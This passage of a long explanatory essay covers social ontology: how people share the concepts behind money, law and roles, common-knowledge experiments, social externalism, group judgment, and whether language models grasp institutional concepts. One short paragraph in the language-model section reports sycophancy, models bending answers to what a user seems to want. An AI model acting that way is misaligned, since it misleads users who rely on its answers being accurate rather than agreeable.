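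The evidence that roles tell readers what a person *knows* is weaker. Readers slowed down when a fellow patient, rather than a doctor, mentioned a patient's stomach ulcer. But this difference disappears under the researchers' preset rule for excluding unusual reading times. They dropped the rule because it removed the slowdowns they were looking for, which is a sensible reason, though they gave it after seeing the data. They also say that their work does not imply that people reason faster about roles than about minds. Readers could have a single intuitive theory, about minds, and use a person's job as a clue to what that person wants and knows.

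The evidence for a separate stance would be stronger if people who find it hard to work out what others believe could still say what a referee must do and who can overrule her. Role reasoning would then not depend on reading minds. In brain scans, Jenkins and colleagues found similar activity for people and companies. This gives no sign of a separate system, but they did not compare roles with desires.

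Tomasello's account and the institutional stance also make different predictions about what children should understand first. On Tomasello's account, understanding institutions grows out of joint activity, so children should understand roles in games they play before roles they have only watched, and those with more practice in joint play should be ahead. On the institutional stance, children have a grammar of roles, so a child who has learned the individual roles should understand a new combination of them at once, even without taking part. An experimenter could test this by teaching children two simple roles and then showing them an unfamiliar group that combines them.

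*Cognitive representations of social relationships and their developmental origins* argues that knowledge of relationships between individuals rests on early or innate core knowledge, which already shows in infancy. If so, an infant who expects particular people to treat each other in certain ways may be tracking their relationship, so her expectation would not by itself be evidence that she understands roles in an institution.

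The late age in the studies of officials seems to conflict with the claim that the institutional stance emerges early. Dunham is an author of both, and the findings are compatible if small children can follow roles and rules without knowing that these depend on recognition. But then the early stance does not explain how children later discover this dependence. Noyes and colleagues describe children as *building* a theory of institutions by the end of their seventh year, which sounds more like learning than an innate ability. Studies in societies with little schooling or few officials could help identify the cause. If children there also came to understand recognition at eight or nine, general mental development would be the likelier cause, whereas wide variation in the age would suggest that experience matters more.

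## In what sense is the thinking shared?

Searle explains institutions by what "we" accept and Tomasello by what "we" intend, but people could share the thinking behind money or law to different degrees. They may only have matching expectations and know that these match. They may also divide up knowledge, with most people relying on experts to settle what their words refer to. Some philosophers go further and count a legal system as part of its users' thinking. The strongest claim is that a group can itself reach a judgment, perhaps one that most of its members reject.

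### Matching expectations

On Lewis's account, people who follow a convention have common knowledge of it. *The Psychology of Coordination and Common Knowledge* (Thomas, DeScioli and colleagues, 2014) tested whether common knowledge changes what people do. The four experiments involved a total of 1,033 people, according to Pacific Standard's *Common Knowledge Makes Us More Cooperative*. Each participant played a butcher or a baker. The baker could make dinner rolls for a small but certain profit, or hot dog buns for a larger profit, but only if the butcher made hot dogs. The butcher would make hot dogs only if their price was high that day.

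The researchers varied what the players knew about each other's knowledge. Kyle Thomas, the lead author, gave the approximate results in Harvard Gazette's *Understanding common knowledge* (2015):

| What the baker knows | Share who chose to cooperate |
|---|---|
| The price is high, but not whether the butcher knows it | 15% |
| The butcher also knows the price, or even knows that she knows it | 50% |
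| A loudspeaker has announced the price to everyone | 85% |

In a 2016 talk, his co-author Steven Pinker put the figures at about 10 per cent, just under half and about 90 per cent, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Uncommon Insights Into Common Knowledge*.

The middle result is surprising. Suppose the baker knows that the butcher has heard the price, but the butcher doesn't know that she has heard it too. He is then in the same position as the players in the first row, and only about 15 per cent of them cooperated. By the earlier calculation for tokens, she should make buns only if they earn nearly seven times as much as rolls. Many players in her position made buns anyway, perhaps because they were encouraged that the butcher knew the price and didn't work out what he would do.

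A loudspeaker could also bring people together without making them think about each other's knowledge. Similarly, corals use the full moon as a signal to release their eggs and sperm at the same time. De Freitas, Huang and Pinker (2026) therefore asked what people infer from a public event, in *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge*. In one story, Edward and his neighbour Sally see a car crash right in front of them. In another version, Sally's roommate tells her about the crash and says that Edward saw it, but Edward has no idea that Sally knows.

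Participants rated their confidence that one character knew that the other knew, and so on, for up to six layers. When both characters had seen an event together, average confidence was 87.7 per cent for knowledge of the event itself and 72.5 per cent for six layers. A second study used videos, such as one of two security guards who see a coffee spill. When the guards saw it in full view of each other, 89.5 per cent of participants agreed with a commentator who credited them with 18 layers of knowledge, far more than anyone can follow. When each guard saw it from a hiding place, 17.5 per cent agreed, even though neither guard knew that the other knew.

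People therefore seem to assume any number of layers when an event is public, and sometimes when it is not. De Freitas and colleagues think this combination helps explain both how people coordinate and why they get caught up in bank runs and panic buying. However, their experiments dealt with pairs of people who witness an accident, not with a currency.

Lederman (2017), in *Common Knowledge*, sees little force in the objection that a finite mind cannot hold an infinite series of layers. He already has infinitely many beliefs about Santa Claus, since for every number above zero, he believes that nobody has seen Santa Claus exactly that many times. It is less clear that people *need* so many layers. Lederman sees considerable appeal in the reply that four might be enough to make something public, since people lose track of longer chains.

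People may not even need four if they can rely on the past. *Mindreading for Cooperation*, a dissertation, argues that people can act together without common knowledge of their goals, and notes that they often coordinate by repeating choices that worked before. A baker who has spent her tokens at the mill every week for ten years can expect to spend them there next week, without considering what the miller thinks she thinks. In the hot dog game, the price changed from day to day, so players had no such record. Common knowledge probably matters most when people start using a currency, switch to another or begin to lose confidence in it.

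### Relying on experts

The philosopher Hilary Putnam writes in *The Meaning of "Meaning"* (1975) that he cannot tell an elm from a beech, and that his concept of one is exactly the same as his concept of the other. Yet when he says "elm" he refers to elms, and if he points at a beech and calls it an elm, he is wrong. His two words refer to different trees because of other English speakers, some of whom can tell the trees apart, and not because of anything he knows about trees.

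Putnam calls this arrangement the *division of linguistic labor*. Many people wear gold rings, some sell them, and a few can test whether the metal is gold, but all of them can talk about gold. Such words are more like a steamship, which needs a crew, than a hammer, which one person can use.

Putnam's argument is about what words refer to. Burge (1979), in *Individualism and the mental*, extends it to what people think. He imagines a patient who has many true beliefs about his arthritis, including that it hurts more in his wrists than in his ankles, but who also believes it has spread to his thigh. His doctor tells him this is impossible, because arthritis is an inflammation of the joints, and the patient accepts the correction.

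Burge then imagines that the same man has had the same bodily history and heard the same words, but in a community where doctors also use "arthritis" for ailments of the thigh. There, the man's word does not mean arthritis, so when he says "I have arthritis in my thigh" he expresses a different belief, which may well be true, even though nothing inside him has changed. Burge concludes that what a person thinks depends partly on the person's community, a view called social externalism. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Foundations of Mind* explains that Burge disagrees with Putnam's slogan that meanings aren't in the head. For Burge, the man's thoughts themselves differ between the two cases, although what makes them differ lies partly outside him.

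The argument also applies to contracts. Suppose Dan agrees by phone to paint a neighbour's fence for £200. He thinks they have no contract because neither has signed anything. In England he is mistaken, since most contracts don't have to be in writing. In a country where lawyers used "contract" only for signed documents, a man with the same history who said the same thing would be right. Dan has never heard of offer, acceptance or consideration, the main requirements for a contract in English law, but he can still have a false belief about contracts. He only needs to use the word in roughly the right situations and be willing to accept correction from people who know more.

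A critic could say that Burge's patient has his own concept, which covers thighs as well as joints, and that the doctor teaches him a new one. If so, his original belief was true, and it is hard to see why he gives it up instead of pointing out that he and the doctor mean different things. This reply is not decisive, because the patient may just be adopting the doctor's vocabulary to get treatment. McKinsey, in *Curing Folk Psychology of 'Arthritis'*, thinks philosophers on both sides have overestimated what the example proves.

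Courts can change people's obligations by ruling that a contract exists, whereas doctors do not cause arthritis by diagnosing it. If a judge rules that Dan's phone call created a contract, Dan has to paint the fence or pay damages, even if the judge has misread the law, unless a higher court reverses the ruling. People therefore rely on courts to settle their rights as well as the meaning of the word "contract". Someone must also have a view about what makes a contract and apply it without deferring to anyone else. If every judge only deferred to other judges, there would be nothing for Dan to be wrong about.

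It is harder to say whom people defer to about money. A cashier will accept a bank's word that a note is a forgery. American survey respondents disagreed about whether old dollars were still money, but nobody asked them whether they would change their minds if an economist corrected them. A social externalist could say that respondents who would accept the correction share one concept and have different conceptions of it. Those who would insist on their own criteria may have different concepts.

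### Does a legal system do some of the thinking?

In *The Extended Mind* (1998), the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers imagine Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes addresses in a notebook. They argue that the notebook is part of Otto's mind because it does for him what memory does for other people. Shaun Gallagher and Anthony Crisafi apply this idea to legal systems and museums in *Mental Institutions* (2009). They use "mental institution" to mean a product of many people's thinking that others use to solve their own problems.

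Gallagher and Crisafi compare two ways of judging whether someone's claim is legitimate. A person can weigh the facts by her own sense of fairness, or she can work through questions and rules that legal experts have prepared. They argue that in the second case the legal system carries out part of the reasoning. Contracts do something similar by preserving a decision that several people made together. With a tax form, for example, a taxpayer can add line 4 to line 7, take the smaller of two numbers, and arrive at the right amount without understanding the policy behind any of the lines.

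The main objection is Frederick Adams and Kenneth Aizawa's argument against the extended mind in general. They accept that a notebook can affect Otto's thinking and that his thinking affects what he writes, but they argue that a thing can interact closely with a process without being part of it. A mathematician may need a pencil to do a long calculation, but the pencil doesn't do any mathematics. They use the term *coupling-constitution fallacy* for the mistake of concluding that something is part of a process because it interacts with it. By their standard, the tax form guides the taxpayer's thinking, but all the thinking happens in her head and in the heads of the people who designed the form.

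Defenders of the extended mind reply that this objection assumes a thinker who is already complete before picking up a tool. Gallagher holds that thinking is an activity in which people engage with their surroundings, and that some kinds of thinking exist only while people engage with an institution. Without contract law, a judge could feel that Dan had treated his neighbour badly, but could not conclude that Dan had breached a contract.

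This is true, but it does not answer the objection. The content of the judge's conclusion depends on contract law, just as the content of a patient's belief about arthritis depends on how doctors use the word. Burge did not need to claim that the doctors were part of the patient's mind. The judge's reasoning is also distinct from her verdict. The court's rules help make her words a verdict, but what makes them a verdict need not be part of the thinking that led to them.

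The anthropologist Pascal Boyer defends a simpler account in Cognition and Culture's *What is an institution, that people may participate in it?*, drawing on work by Dan Sperber and Christophe Heintz. A law court works because many people have ideas about what the laws are, what counts as property, and who should know or decide what. The judge, the plaintiff and the defendant each have some of these ideas, which spread from person to person through speech and documents, so there doesn't have to be a separate entity called "the justice system" that thinks.

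Boyer admits that most people feel an institution is something more than this, but he suspects the feeling is a useful illusion. Predicting what will happen in court from the goals and beliefs of everyone involved would be far too difficult, and it is much easier to treat the justice system as a single thing that behaves reliably. This may also be how people manage without many layers of common knowledge. A shopkeeper can expect "the law" to punish theft without considering what the police believe about the judges.

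Boyer and Gallagher would agree that a court could hardly function without its statutes, files and procedures. They disagree about whether these things count as part of anyone's thinking, and no experiment so far has given us a reason to count them.

### Three judges and a contract

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit use an example from legal theory to argue that groups can have judgments of their own. Three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. By law, he is liable if and only if there was a valid contract and he breached it.

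| | Was the contract valid? | Did he breach it? | Is he liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge B | Yes | No | No |
| Judge C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority's views are inconsistent, even though each judge's are consistent. Two of the three judges think the contract was valid, two think the defendant breached it, and two think he is not liable.

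If the court votes only on the outcome, the defendant wins, although a majority rejects each possible ground for letting him off. If it votes on the two premises and draws the conclusion from them, he loses, although most of the judges think he should win. The judges' views are the same in both cases, so the result depends on the procedure.

This conflict would not be rare. If each judge decided each question by tossing a coin, it would arise in 6 of the 64 possible combinations of votes, or about 9 per cent of cases. With a very large number of judges, the figure would approach 25 per cent. Both premises would win majorities a quarter of the time, but only about a quarter of the judges would accept both, so a majority would nearly always reject the conclusion. Real judges hear the same evidence, so their votes are not independent and the true rate will differ.

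A different voting rule would not remove the problem. In 2002, List and Pettit proved that no rule can do all of the following: accept every combination of consistent individual judgments, give every judge the same influence, treat every question in the same way, and always produce a complete and consistent set of answers. A court that votes only on the premises does not treat every question in the same way, because it never counts votes on liability.

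The conflict can be even sharper with three premises. Suppose the defendant is liable only if the contract was valid, he breached it and the breach caused a loss, and each of the three judges rejects a different premise. Every premise passes by two votes to one, so the court finds him liable, although all three judges think he is not.

These examples refute the view that a group believes something only if most of its members do. *Shaping the Institutional Mind* (2025) attributes this view to the philosopher Anthony Quinton, who held that saying the working class is determined to resist a law means that all or most workers are determined to resist it. But the examples do not show that the court has a mind. The procedure and the judges' votes on the premises completely determine the result, which a clerk could work out on paper.

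List and Pettit's case for group minds also relies on *functionalism*, the view that a belief is identified by the role it plays, such as guiding action and fitting with other beliefs, and not by what it is made of. On this view, an organisation has beliefs if it forms judgments, keeps them consistent over time and acts on them. A company that keeps to its commitments for decades might qualify, though a panel that meets for one case hardly does. Critics reply that only conscious beings have beliefs, or that beliefs are involuntary whereas a group chooses its position by deliberating. The example of the three judges shows that a group's judgment can differ from its members' judgments, but whether the group's judgment is a *mental* state depends on a much older dispute about what minds are.

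### What a bank knew

In *United States v. Bank of New England*, a court credited a bank with knowledge that none of its employees had. As *Shaping the Institutional Mind* describes the case, the law required banks to report cash transfers above $10,000. Three tellers cashed separate cheques for one customer, each below that sum but together above it. The tellers knew about the cheques, and their supervisor knew about the rule. The employees were all acquitted because none of them knew both, but the court convicted the bank, which it "considered to have acquired the collective knowledge of its employees".

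Under the older legal doctrine, a company knows only what at least one of its employees knows. Large companies could therefore escape conviction by dividing information so that no employee had all of it, which gave them a reason to keep employees ignorant. After the ruling, most banks began to track deposits with software that catches such cases. *Shaping the Institutional Mind* concludes that by treating the bank as a single knower, the court gave banks a reason to become more like one, rather than detecting knowledge the bank already had.

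This explains well why it can be useful to say that a company knows something, but it is weak evidence that groups have minds. A law that punished a bank for failing to combine its information would have had the same effect, without treating the bank as knowing anything.

Philosophers disagree about who does the thinking even in much smaller groups. Schmitz's *Co-Subjective Consciousness Constitutes Collectives* sets out the main positions for two people taking a walk together. Michael Bratman thinks each can simply intend that they walk together. Searle thinks they have an irreducible "we"-intention that exists only in their individual minds. Margaret Gilbert holds that their commitment to the walk already creates a plural subject, which is more than the two of them.

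Schmitz also accepts collective subjects, but says they are just individuals aware of one another as partners in what they believe or intend. In a corporation, people have this awareness through their roles, as when the chairwoman gives an order *as* chairwoman. On this view, the officers of a newly registered company still have to grow into their roles before the company can function properly. Schmitz's account gives a company a real point of view but no mind apart from the people who work for it.

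### What money, corporations and laws each need

Money depends on people having matching expectations. A village that uses shells as money may need little else, if people can recognise the shells. Modern money also depends on experts, because few people can detect a good forgery or check whether a bank's records are correct. A central bank's committee may vote on policy, but a currency can exist without such a committee, as the Swiss dinar did in northern Iraq.

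Laws need more deference than money does, at least in a modern state, where nobody knows every statute. Citizens rely on lawyers, lawyers rely on courts, and all of them rely on written records. A village can have binding customs without a legislature, so law does not require voting. But a parliament or panel of judges that decides by majority needs a procedure to keep its decisions consistent.

Corporations depend on everything that the law behind them depends on, but not all of them need collective judgment. In many countries one person can found, own and run a company, so its decisions require only that person's judgment. A company with a board of directors can face the same problem as the judges. The directors may agree in March that a contract is valid and in April that the company has breached it, but in May most of them may oppose paying damages. They must then either overrule the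 majority or contradict the company's earlier decisions.

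## Can a language model have the concept of money?

The judges, shopkeepers and directors in the examples so far could all own money and sign contracts. A *language model*, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learns about these things mainly from text. In training, it computes a probability for every word or word fragment that might come next in a passage. The training process then adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to slightly reduce its error. It repeats this over an enormous amount of text, including contracts, court rulings and arguments about money. Developers then train the model further by rewarding answers that people prefer and, often, the completion of tasks.

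### Trees and Christmas

A contributor to an online forum imagined an alien AI that watches Earth without ever affecting it. The AI would find the concept of a tree useful, because after seeing a trunk and leaves it could predict that there were roots. It would also find the concept of Christmas useful, because people in many places change their behaviour in similar ways at about the same time each year. The AI's predictions about roots would still come true if people lost the concept of a tree, but its predictions about late December would fail if they lost the concept of Christmas, because Christmas would no longer exist.

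To the alien, both concepts are just patterns that improve its forecasts, and so is adulthood. To predict whether a young woman will be allowed to sign a contract, the alien should ask whether her society counts her as an adult, and her age is only a guide to that. But the people it watches use the line between child and adult to decide what to do, so where they draw it changes what happens.

The alien is a *predictor*, which uses a concept to forecast what people do. People who celebrate Christmas are *participants*, because their own use of the concept helps keep Christmas in existence. In the baker's village, a predictor might estimate that 60 per cent of traders will accept a token. The baker can make the same estimate, but if she accepts a token, she becomes one of the traders who do.

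A predictor can influence what it predicts, rather than only observe it, if people hear its forecasts. Suppose the alien announced that only 30 per cent of traders would accept tokens. That is below the baker's tipping point of 40 per cent, so traders who believed the forecast would refuse tokens and make it come true. A chatbot can influence people who ask it about money in the same way.

A model could have the concept of money without being a participant. Thomasson's foreigner, pointing at a pile of dollar bills, refers to money without doing anything to sustain it. But the foreigner can see the bills, and the alien can watch people pay. A model trained only on text has encountered only sentences about paying, so we need a reason to think its internal states are about money and not just the word "money".

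### What the system is for

The philosopher Patrick Butlin argued in 2021 that what a system represents depends on its function. A fuel gauge represents the amount of petrol in the tank because its function is to carry information about that amount. To find out what an AI system represents, we should ask what information it needs in order to do what its makers built it to do.

Butlin applied this idea to GPT-3, a language model from 2020 whose function was to produce likely continuations of a text. It needed information about which words tend to follow which, so on his view it could represent the word "skin" but not skin itself. By the same reasoning, it could represent the word "money" but not money itself.

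GPT-3 answered 64.3 per cent of the questions correctly in a trivia test. But Butlin replied that a model can name the king before John without representing any kings, if it represents that sentences like "John succeeded Richard I" are common. For Butlin, only the function that guided a system's design or training counts, so it makes no difference that people use GPT-3 to look up facts, just as using a shoe to knock in a nail does not make it a hammer.

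A medical triage chatbot has a function in the world, which is to find out what is wrong with a patient and recommend what to do. It therefore needs to represent the patient's symptoms, and if it gets them wrong, its advice will probably be wrong too. To have concepts, it must also be able to recombine what it represents. If it can represent a swollen ankle and a red calf, it should be able to represent a red ankle and a swollen calf. Butlin expected good chatbots to have this ability, since they need it to form and test hypotheses about what is wrong.

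A chatbot has no skin, so it is not obvious how it could share the human concept of a rash. Butlin's answer is social externalism, on which the chatbot can share the concept by deferring to people who use the same word, as Putnam does about elms and Burge's patient does about arthritis. Suppose the chatbot knows that a tattoo is an ink mark on the skin, and it calls a drawing in marker pen a tattoo. If the patient it is talking to corrects it and it changes how it uses the word, it is deferring to her, and its concept can have the same content as hers even though it has never seen a tattoo.

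Unlike Burge's patient, who has felt arthritis but knows little medicine, the chatbot has never felt anything, though it might know the textbooks. Some philosophers think that nobody can have the concept of pain, or of red, without having had the experience. Even if they are right, that doesn't rule out the chatbot having the concept of money, because no particular sensation reveals that a note is legal tender.

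Developers now train models to do more than continue text, so Butlin's verdict on GPT-3 does not carry over to present models. If developers train a model to keep accounts and reward it only when the right customer gets the right invoice, training will favour internal changes that help the model keep track of who owes what to whom. By Butlin's criterion, the model would then have a function that concerns debts, and some of its internal states should represent them. Rewarding answers that people prefer gives weaker support for this conclusion, because someone who doesn't know the right answer about an overdraft may prefer a wrong one.

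Pock, Ye and Moore (2023), in *LLMs grasp morality in concept*, disagree with Butlin, arguing that even models without such further training already grasp social constructions like morality and gender. On their theory, the concept of fairness consists of everything that fairness signifies and everything that signifies it, and a model learns these connections as training adjusts its weights. Their conclusion follows easily from this definition if the training text represents society faithfully. But the definition doesn't distinguish mastering what people say about money from thinking about money, and Butlin was trying to explain that distinction.

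### What makes an output mean something?

Suppose a bank turns down Lucie's mortgage application because an AI system called SmartCredit has given her a score of 550. In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) use this example to ask what makes the number an assessment of her creditworthiness. Even if the bank showed her all of the network's roughly 150,000 connections, she would not find the answer there, just as a laboratory could not find a banknote's value in its paper and ink. She can learn more from the system's history, because its designers trained it on millions of old cases until its scores came close to those of human credit assessors. With different data, the same network could have learned to guess people's favourite films.

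Cappelen and Dever propose an externalist theory that does not assume a human mind. On this theory, SmartCredit's output is about credit risk because of its causal history, and we can say so without deciding whether the system is conscious.

*Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (Mandelkern and Linzen, 2023) makes a similar case for language models. People today can refer to the mathematician Peano without having met him because they belong to a community that uses his name for him. The text a model learns from also has a history that connects its words to the world. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that this connection may be enough for the model's words to refer. If so, the model's word "money" refers to money.

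*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) replies that a speaker can borrow a word's reference only by *intending* to use the word as others do. The paper attributes this condition to Saul Kripke, one of the founders of externalism. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) is more sympathetic to externalism but finds it incomplete, because a shared history explains only how a model's words connect to earlier human uses.

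*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a 2026 overview, discusses another way a model's words could refer to things, which the philosopher Grindrod takes from Ruth Millikan's theory of language. Grindrod argues that a model produces words by using a mapping between its internal states and the world, so its words can be true or false. The overview objects that this would not show that the model has a mind, because the theory leaves open whether the model uses the mapping intentionally.

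Knowing whether the model's words refer to money is not enough to decide whether it has the concept. A photocopy of a loan agreement contains words that refer to money, but the photocopier has no concept of money. Butlin's argument is more helpful here because it concerns what the system does with its representations and whether it accepts correction.

Accepting correction requires more than giving in to whoever disagrees. Dan would change his mind about his contract with the neighbour if a lawyer corrected him, but not if just anyone did. Models often adjust their answers to what a user seems to want, a tendency called *sycophancy*. Arbel (2025) had to design the experiments in *The Generative Reasonable Person* around it. A model that agrees with a lawyer that oral contracts can be binding, and then agrees with the next user that they never are, is not deferring to experts.

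An experimenter could test for deference by giving a model the same correction from a court ruling and from an angry customer. If the model gave more weight to the ruling, across many such cases, it would show the kind of deference that Butlin requires. A critic who thinks deference requires an intention to defer would want more evidence, but would also have to explain how we can tell that Dan has that intention.

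### Is money easier to learn from text than red?

A system trained on text might learn about institutions more easily than about colours or headaches. Statutes and many contracts are themselves texts, whereas a description of red is no substitute for seeing it. *Evolutionarily Primitive Social Entities* (2026) explains Searle's view that institutional facts require language, which other animals lack. In the Bologna study, participants without legal training reported learning many institutional words mainly through language.

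Some evidence fits this idea. *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023) found that models trained only on language did poorly on what things are like to sense or handle, but better on emotion.

However, an abstract concept is not necessarily easy for a model. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) asked 21 models to list what came to mind for 293 abstract nouns, such as "justice" and "theory". They sorted the answers into four kinds: sensory experience and action, inner states and emotions, social life, and word associations. They then compared the kinds of answer that models and people gave for each word. The best model had an average correlation of about 0.38 with people, whereas two groups of people would correlate at an estimated 0.97. Models relied more on word associations and mentioned inner states less often than people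 did. They also resembled one another more than they resembled people.

The models did much better when Chlapanis and colleagues asked them to rate words on dimensions such as emotion. The best came within about 0.1 of the human correlation, and larger models tended to do better, which was not the case in the listing task. Models apparently contain a good deal of information about how people experience these words but use less of it when they answer freely. This is a difference in conception, like the one between the banker and the child. Most of the nouns did not name institutions, so we can learn little about money in particular from the experiment.

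Text is also a limited source on institutions because people write down the official rules more often than they record when everyone ignores them. A currency law may require shops to accept a note that no shop will take. A model that learned mainly from the law would get the rule right but be wrong about what people can buy with the note.

### Standing and obligation

Some critics agree that perception matters little here but think models lack something else. When a judge says "I sentence you to ten years", the words have force because of who is speaking and with what authority. Ceresa and Ceresa (2026), in *The Democratic Ontology Deficit*, argue that a model learns these words the same way it learns a forum post about sentencing. They think institutional language gets its meaning from roles and obligations, which the text does not supply.

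Fenoglio's *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) bases a general version of this objection on the work of the philosopher Robert Brandom. On Brandom's account, a speaker who asserts something takes on a commitment. Others may ask her for reasons, and she may lose credibility if she has none. Fenoglio argues that a model produces sentences, but only people judge whether they are correct and answer for the consequences. He says that the model lacks *normative standing* and that no improvement in its abilities could provide it, because standing is a social position rather than a skill. He leaves open whether future institutions could give AI systems such a position.

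The objection convincingly explains why a model is not a participant in the way a judge or a debtor is, but it is less convincing as a reason to deny that a model has the concept of money. A twelve-year-old can understand what a loan is, even though she usually cannot bind herself by signing a loan agreement. A retired judge still knows what a sentence is, though she can no longer impose one.

Fenoglio could answer that the child and the retired judge still have standing as speakers, since others hold them to what they say. But if a system needs this standing to mean anything at all, the objection applies to every concept, not just institutional ones, and a model lacks the concept of a tree as much as the concept of money. Someone who accepts that the alien observer has a concept of trees has already rejected this requirement.

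### Looking for roles inside a model

Ceresa and Ceresa also looked for evidence inside three small open models, whose internal activity anyone can inspect. They wrote 100 everyday situations, such as a child falling over in a park, and gave each model every situation twice, once telling it to pretend to be a "communal" person and once an "independent" person. They then found the direction in which the model's internal activity differed most between the two versions.

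Next they gave the model 35 situations that contained neither word and measured where its activity fell along that direction. A score of 0 means the activity resembled the "independent" version, and 1 means it resembled the "communal" one, although scores can fall outside this range. They called this contrast *role*. They measured a second contrast, *relationship*, by replacing "communal" with "accountable", and used an existing set of prompts to measure honesty in the same way.

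| Model | Honesty | Role (communal or independent) | Relationship (accountable or independent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 13B | 0.707 | −0.047 | 0.810 |
| Mistral, 7B | 0.728 | 0.008 | 0.326 |
| Llama 3, 8B | 0.905 | −0.039 | 0.801 |

Ceresa and Ceresa conclude that developers have trained honesty into these models but not the structure of civic life. The scores describe a *default orientation*, which is how the model tends to respond when nobody has told it which attitude to take. Someone who sees a child fall over probably won't think about a magistrate's duties, but she may still have the concept of a magistrate.

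The experiment suggests that the models can draw the distinction. Ceresa and Ceresa tested the direction on 20 pairs that they had not used to find it, and it separated the "communal" version from the "independent" one every time. A model with no grasp of the difference would be unlikely to produce this result, unless the direction only tracked the words themselves. The researchers partly addressed that possibility by replacing "communal" with "embedded" in a similar test, which gave almost the same score.

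The word "role" is also misleading. A communal person does not have a role in the way a judge or treasurer does, and Ceresa and Ceresa deliberately kept institutional vocabulary out of the situations. The comparison with honesty is uneven too, because developers have good reason to train models away from dishonesty but no similar reason to train them away from independence. Ceresa and Ceresa accept that they measured the models' internal structure, not what the models can do. Asking a model questions about treasurers would be a better test of whether it understands what a treasurer may do.

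### Models and judges

Posner and Saran (2026), in *Silicon Formalism*, gave GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, a case that the legal scholars Klerman and Spamann had given to 61 US federal judges. A woman is badly hurt in a car that her friend is driving, and the judge must decide whether Kansas or Nebraska law applies. Kansas law limits her damages for pain and suffering to $250,000, while under Nebraska law she would get $750,000.

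A court in Wyoming must apply the law of the state where the accident happened, while a court in South Dakota must apply the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. The experimenters took this to be the state where both people lived. They also varied where the accident happened and which person was more sympathetic, for example by making one a paramedic and the other a drug dealer.

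GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro chose the legally correct state every time. The judges did so 52 per cent of the time, barely better than chance. Neither GPT-5 nor the judges favoured the sympathetic party. GPT-5 could therefore apply an institutional rule to a new case, including when the correct state depended on the court.

Posner and Saran warn that the judges' departures from the law may not all be errors. The South Dakota standard leaves room for discretion, and legal realists have long argued that judges depart from formal rules for moral and practical reasons. Someone who used GPT-5's rulings to predict those of the 61 judges would have been right only about half the time, so a model can know a legal system's rules and still predict its officials' decisions poorly.

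Posner and Saran's earlier study, *Judge AI* (2026), tested an older model, GPT-4o, on an appeal in a war crimes case. The model agreed with professional judges most of the time but followed precedent more strictly, as law students do. They asked it to decide like a professional judge, without success. They suggest that it may have relied naively on the "official story" that judges follow the law rather than make it. If so, the model had learned more about what people write about judging than about how judges decide cases.

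### Models and ordinary people

Models can also reproduce popular views of law that differ from the official ones. Arbel repeated three published studies of ordinary people's judgments about negligence, consent and contracts, using nearly 10,000 simulated decisions. Each decision was made in a new session, so the model could not adjust its answer to fit earlier ones. The models' judgments of negligence, like people's, depended more on what others usually do than on costs and benefits, although textbooks teach the opposite. The models also rated hidden fees in a contract as more enforceable than fair. They were better at identifying which factors matter to people than at estimating how much each one matters.

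Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026), in *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, asked 26 models from 2024 and 2025 what amount would be legally reasonable in 25 situations, and compared their answers with those of about 250 people. The models' answers were broadly similar to people's but usually varied less. These are some of the larger differences:

| What is reasonable? | People's median | Models' median |
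|---|---|---|
| Wait before a criminal trial | 6 weeks | 12 weeks |
| Detention of an immigrant before removal | 10 days | 90 days |
| Car maker's profits spent on extra safety | 15% | 5% |
| Ban on working for a former employer's competitors | 6 months | 12 months |

Patel and colleagues see signs here that models favour governments and companies, but some of the answers may have a simpler explanation. US immigration law sets a period of 90 days for removing someone after a final order, so the models may have recalled the statute, while people used their own sense of fairness. Most models said that a landlord should give 24 hours' notice before entering a home, as several American states require. Recalling statutes would also explain why the models sometimes treated a flexible standard as if it were a fixed rule.

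Models do less well when asked what legal texts mean to ordinary speakers. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) found that their answers were unstable and at best moderately correlated with people's. A chatbot's answer is therefore a poor basis for a judge's view of the ordinary meaning of a word such as "vehicle".

### Models and prices

Results on economic concepts differ a good deal between models. *Value Entanglement* (2026) compared models' ratings of the economic value of things with retail prices and with the same models' moral ratings. The moral ratings were almost unrelated to price. Mistral Small 4's economic ratings correlated at 0.67 with its moral ratings and only 0.45 with price. For Mistral Medium 3.1, the figures were 0.17 and 0.75. The smaller model seems to confuse what is worth a lot of money with what is good. People also use "valuable" for both, but someone who set prices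 by how good things are would soon notice the mistake.

An older model imitated economic attitudes well without a coherent picture behind them. In *Inflation Attitudes of Large Language Models*, Anesti, Hill and Joseph (2025) had GPT-3.5 answer a Bank of England survey as if it were various British householders. Like real households, it reacted strongly to food prices, and it reproduced differences between income groups. But its answers did not fit any consistent account of how inflation works. Newer models may do better, but survey answers alone would not establish that they do.

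The stories about post-America would test the concept of money more directly. A model that understood them should answer that people there can spend shells but not old dollars, as nearly all the American respondents did. But respondents disagreed about whether the old dollars were still *money*. A model that gave nearly the same rating every time, as many models did for the landlord's notice, could still be using the word as some people do, but its ratings would poorly predict how people in general use it.

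## Do AI agents form conventions of their own?

The models that judged car accidents and reasonable waiting times each answered alone, and the questions were about human institutions. Conventions require a group, and developers now often run language models in groups as *AI agents*, which pursue a task by acting through tools, messages or accounts. Groups of agents settle on shared names that nobody chose for them, but it is less clear whether they also create anything like ownership or authority.

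### The naming game

*Sharp transition towards shared vocabularies in multi-agent systems* (Baronchelli, Felici and colleagues, 2006) describes the *naming game*, a simple model of how a group could arrive at a common word without a leader. The agents start with no words and repeatedly meet in pairs. At each meeting, one agent names an object, inventing a word if it has none. If the other agent doesn't know the word, it adds it to its list. If it does, both delete every other word they have for that object. Many words are in use at first, but eventually the whole group can end up using the same one.

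People behave in much the same way. In a blog post, Baronchelli (2026) describes an experiment in which people earned a reward if they and a partner gave the same name to a picture of a face. When anyone could be paired with anyone, one name spread to the whole group. When pairings were more restricted, different local names could survive.

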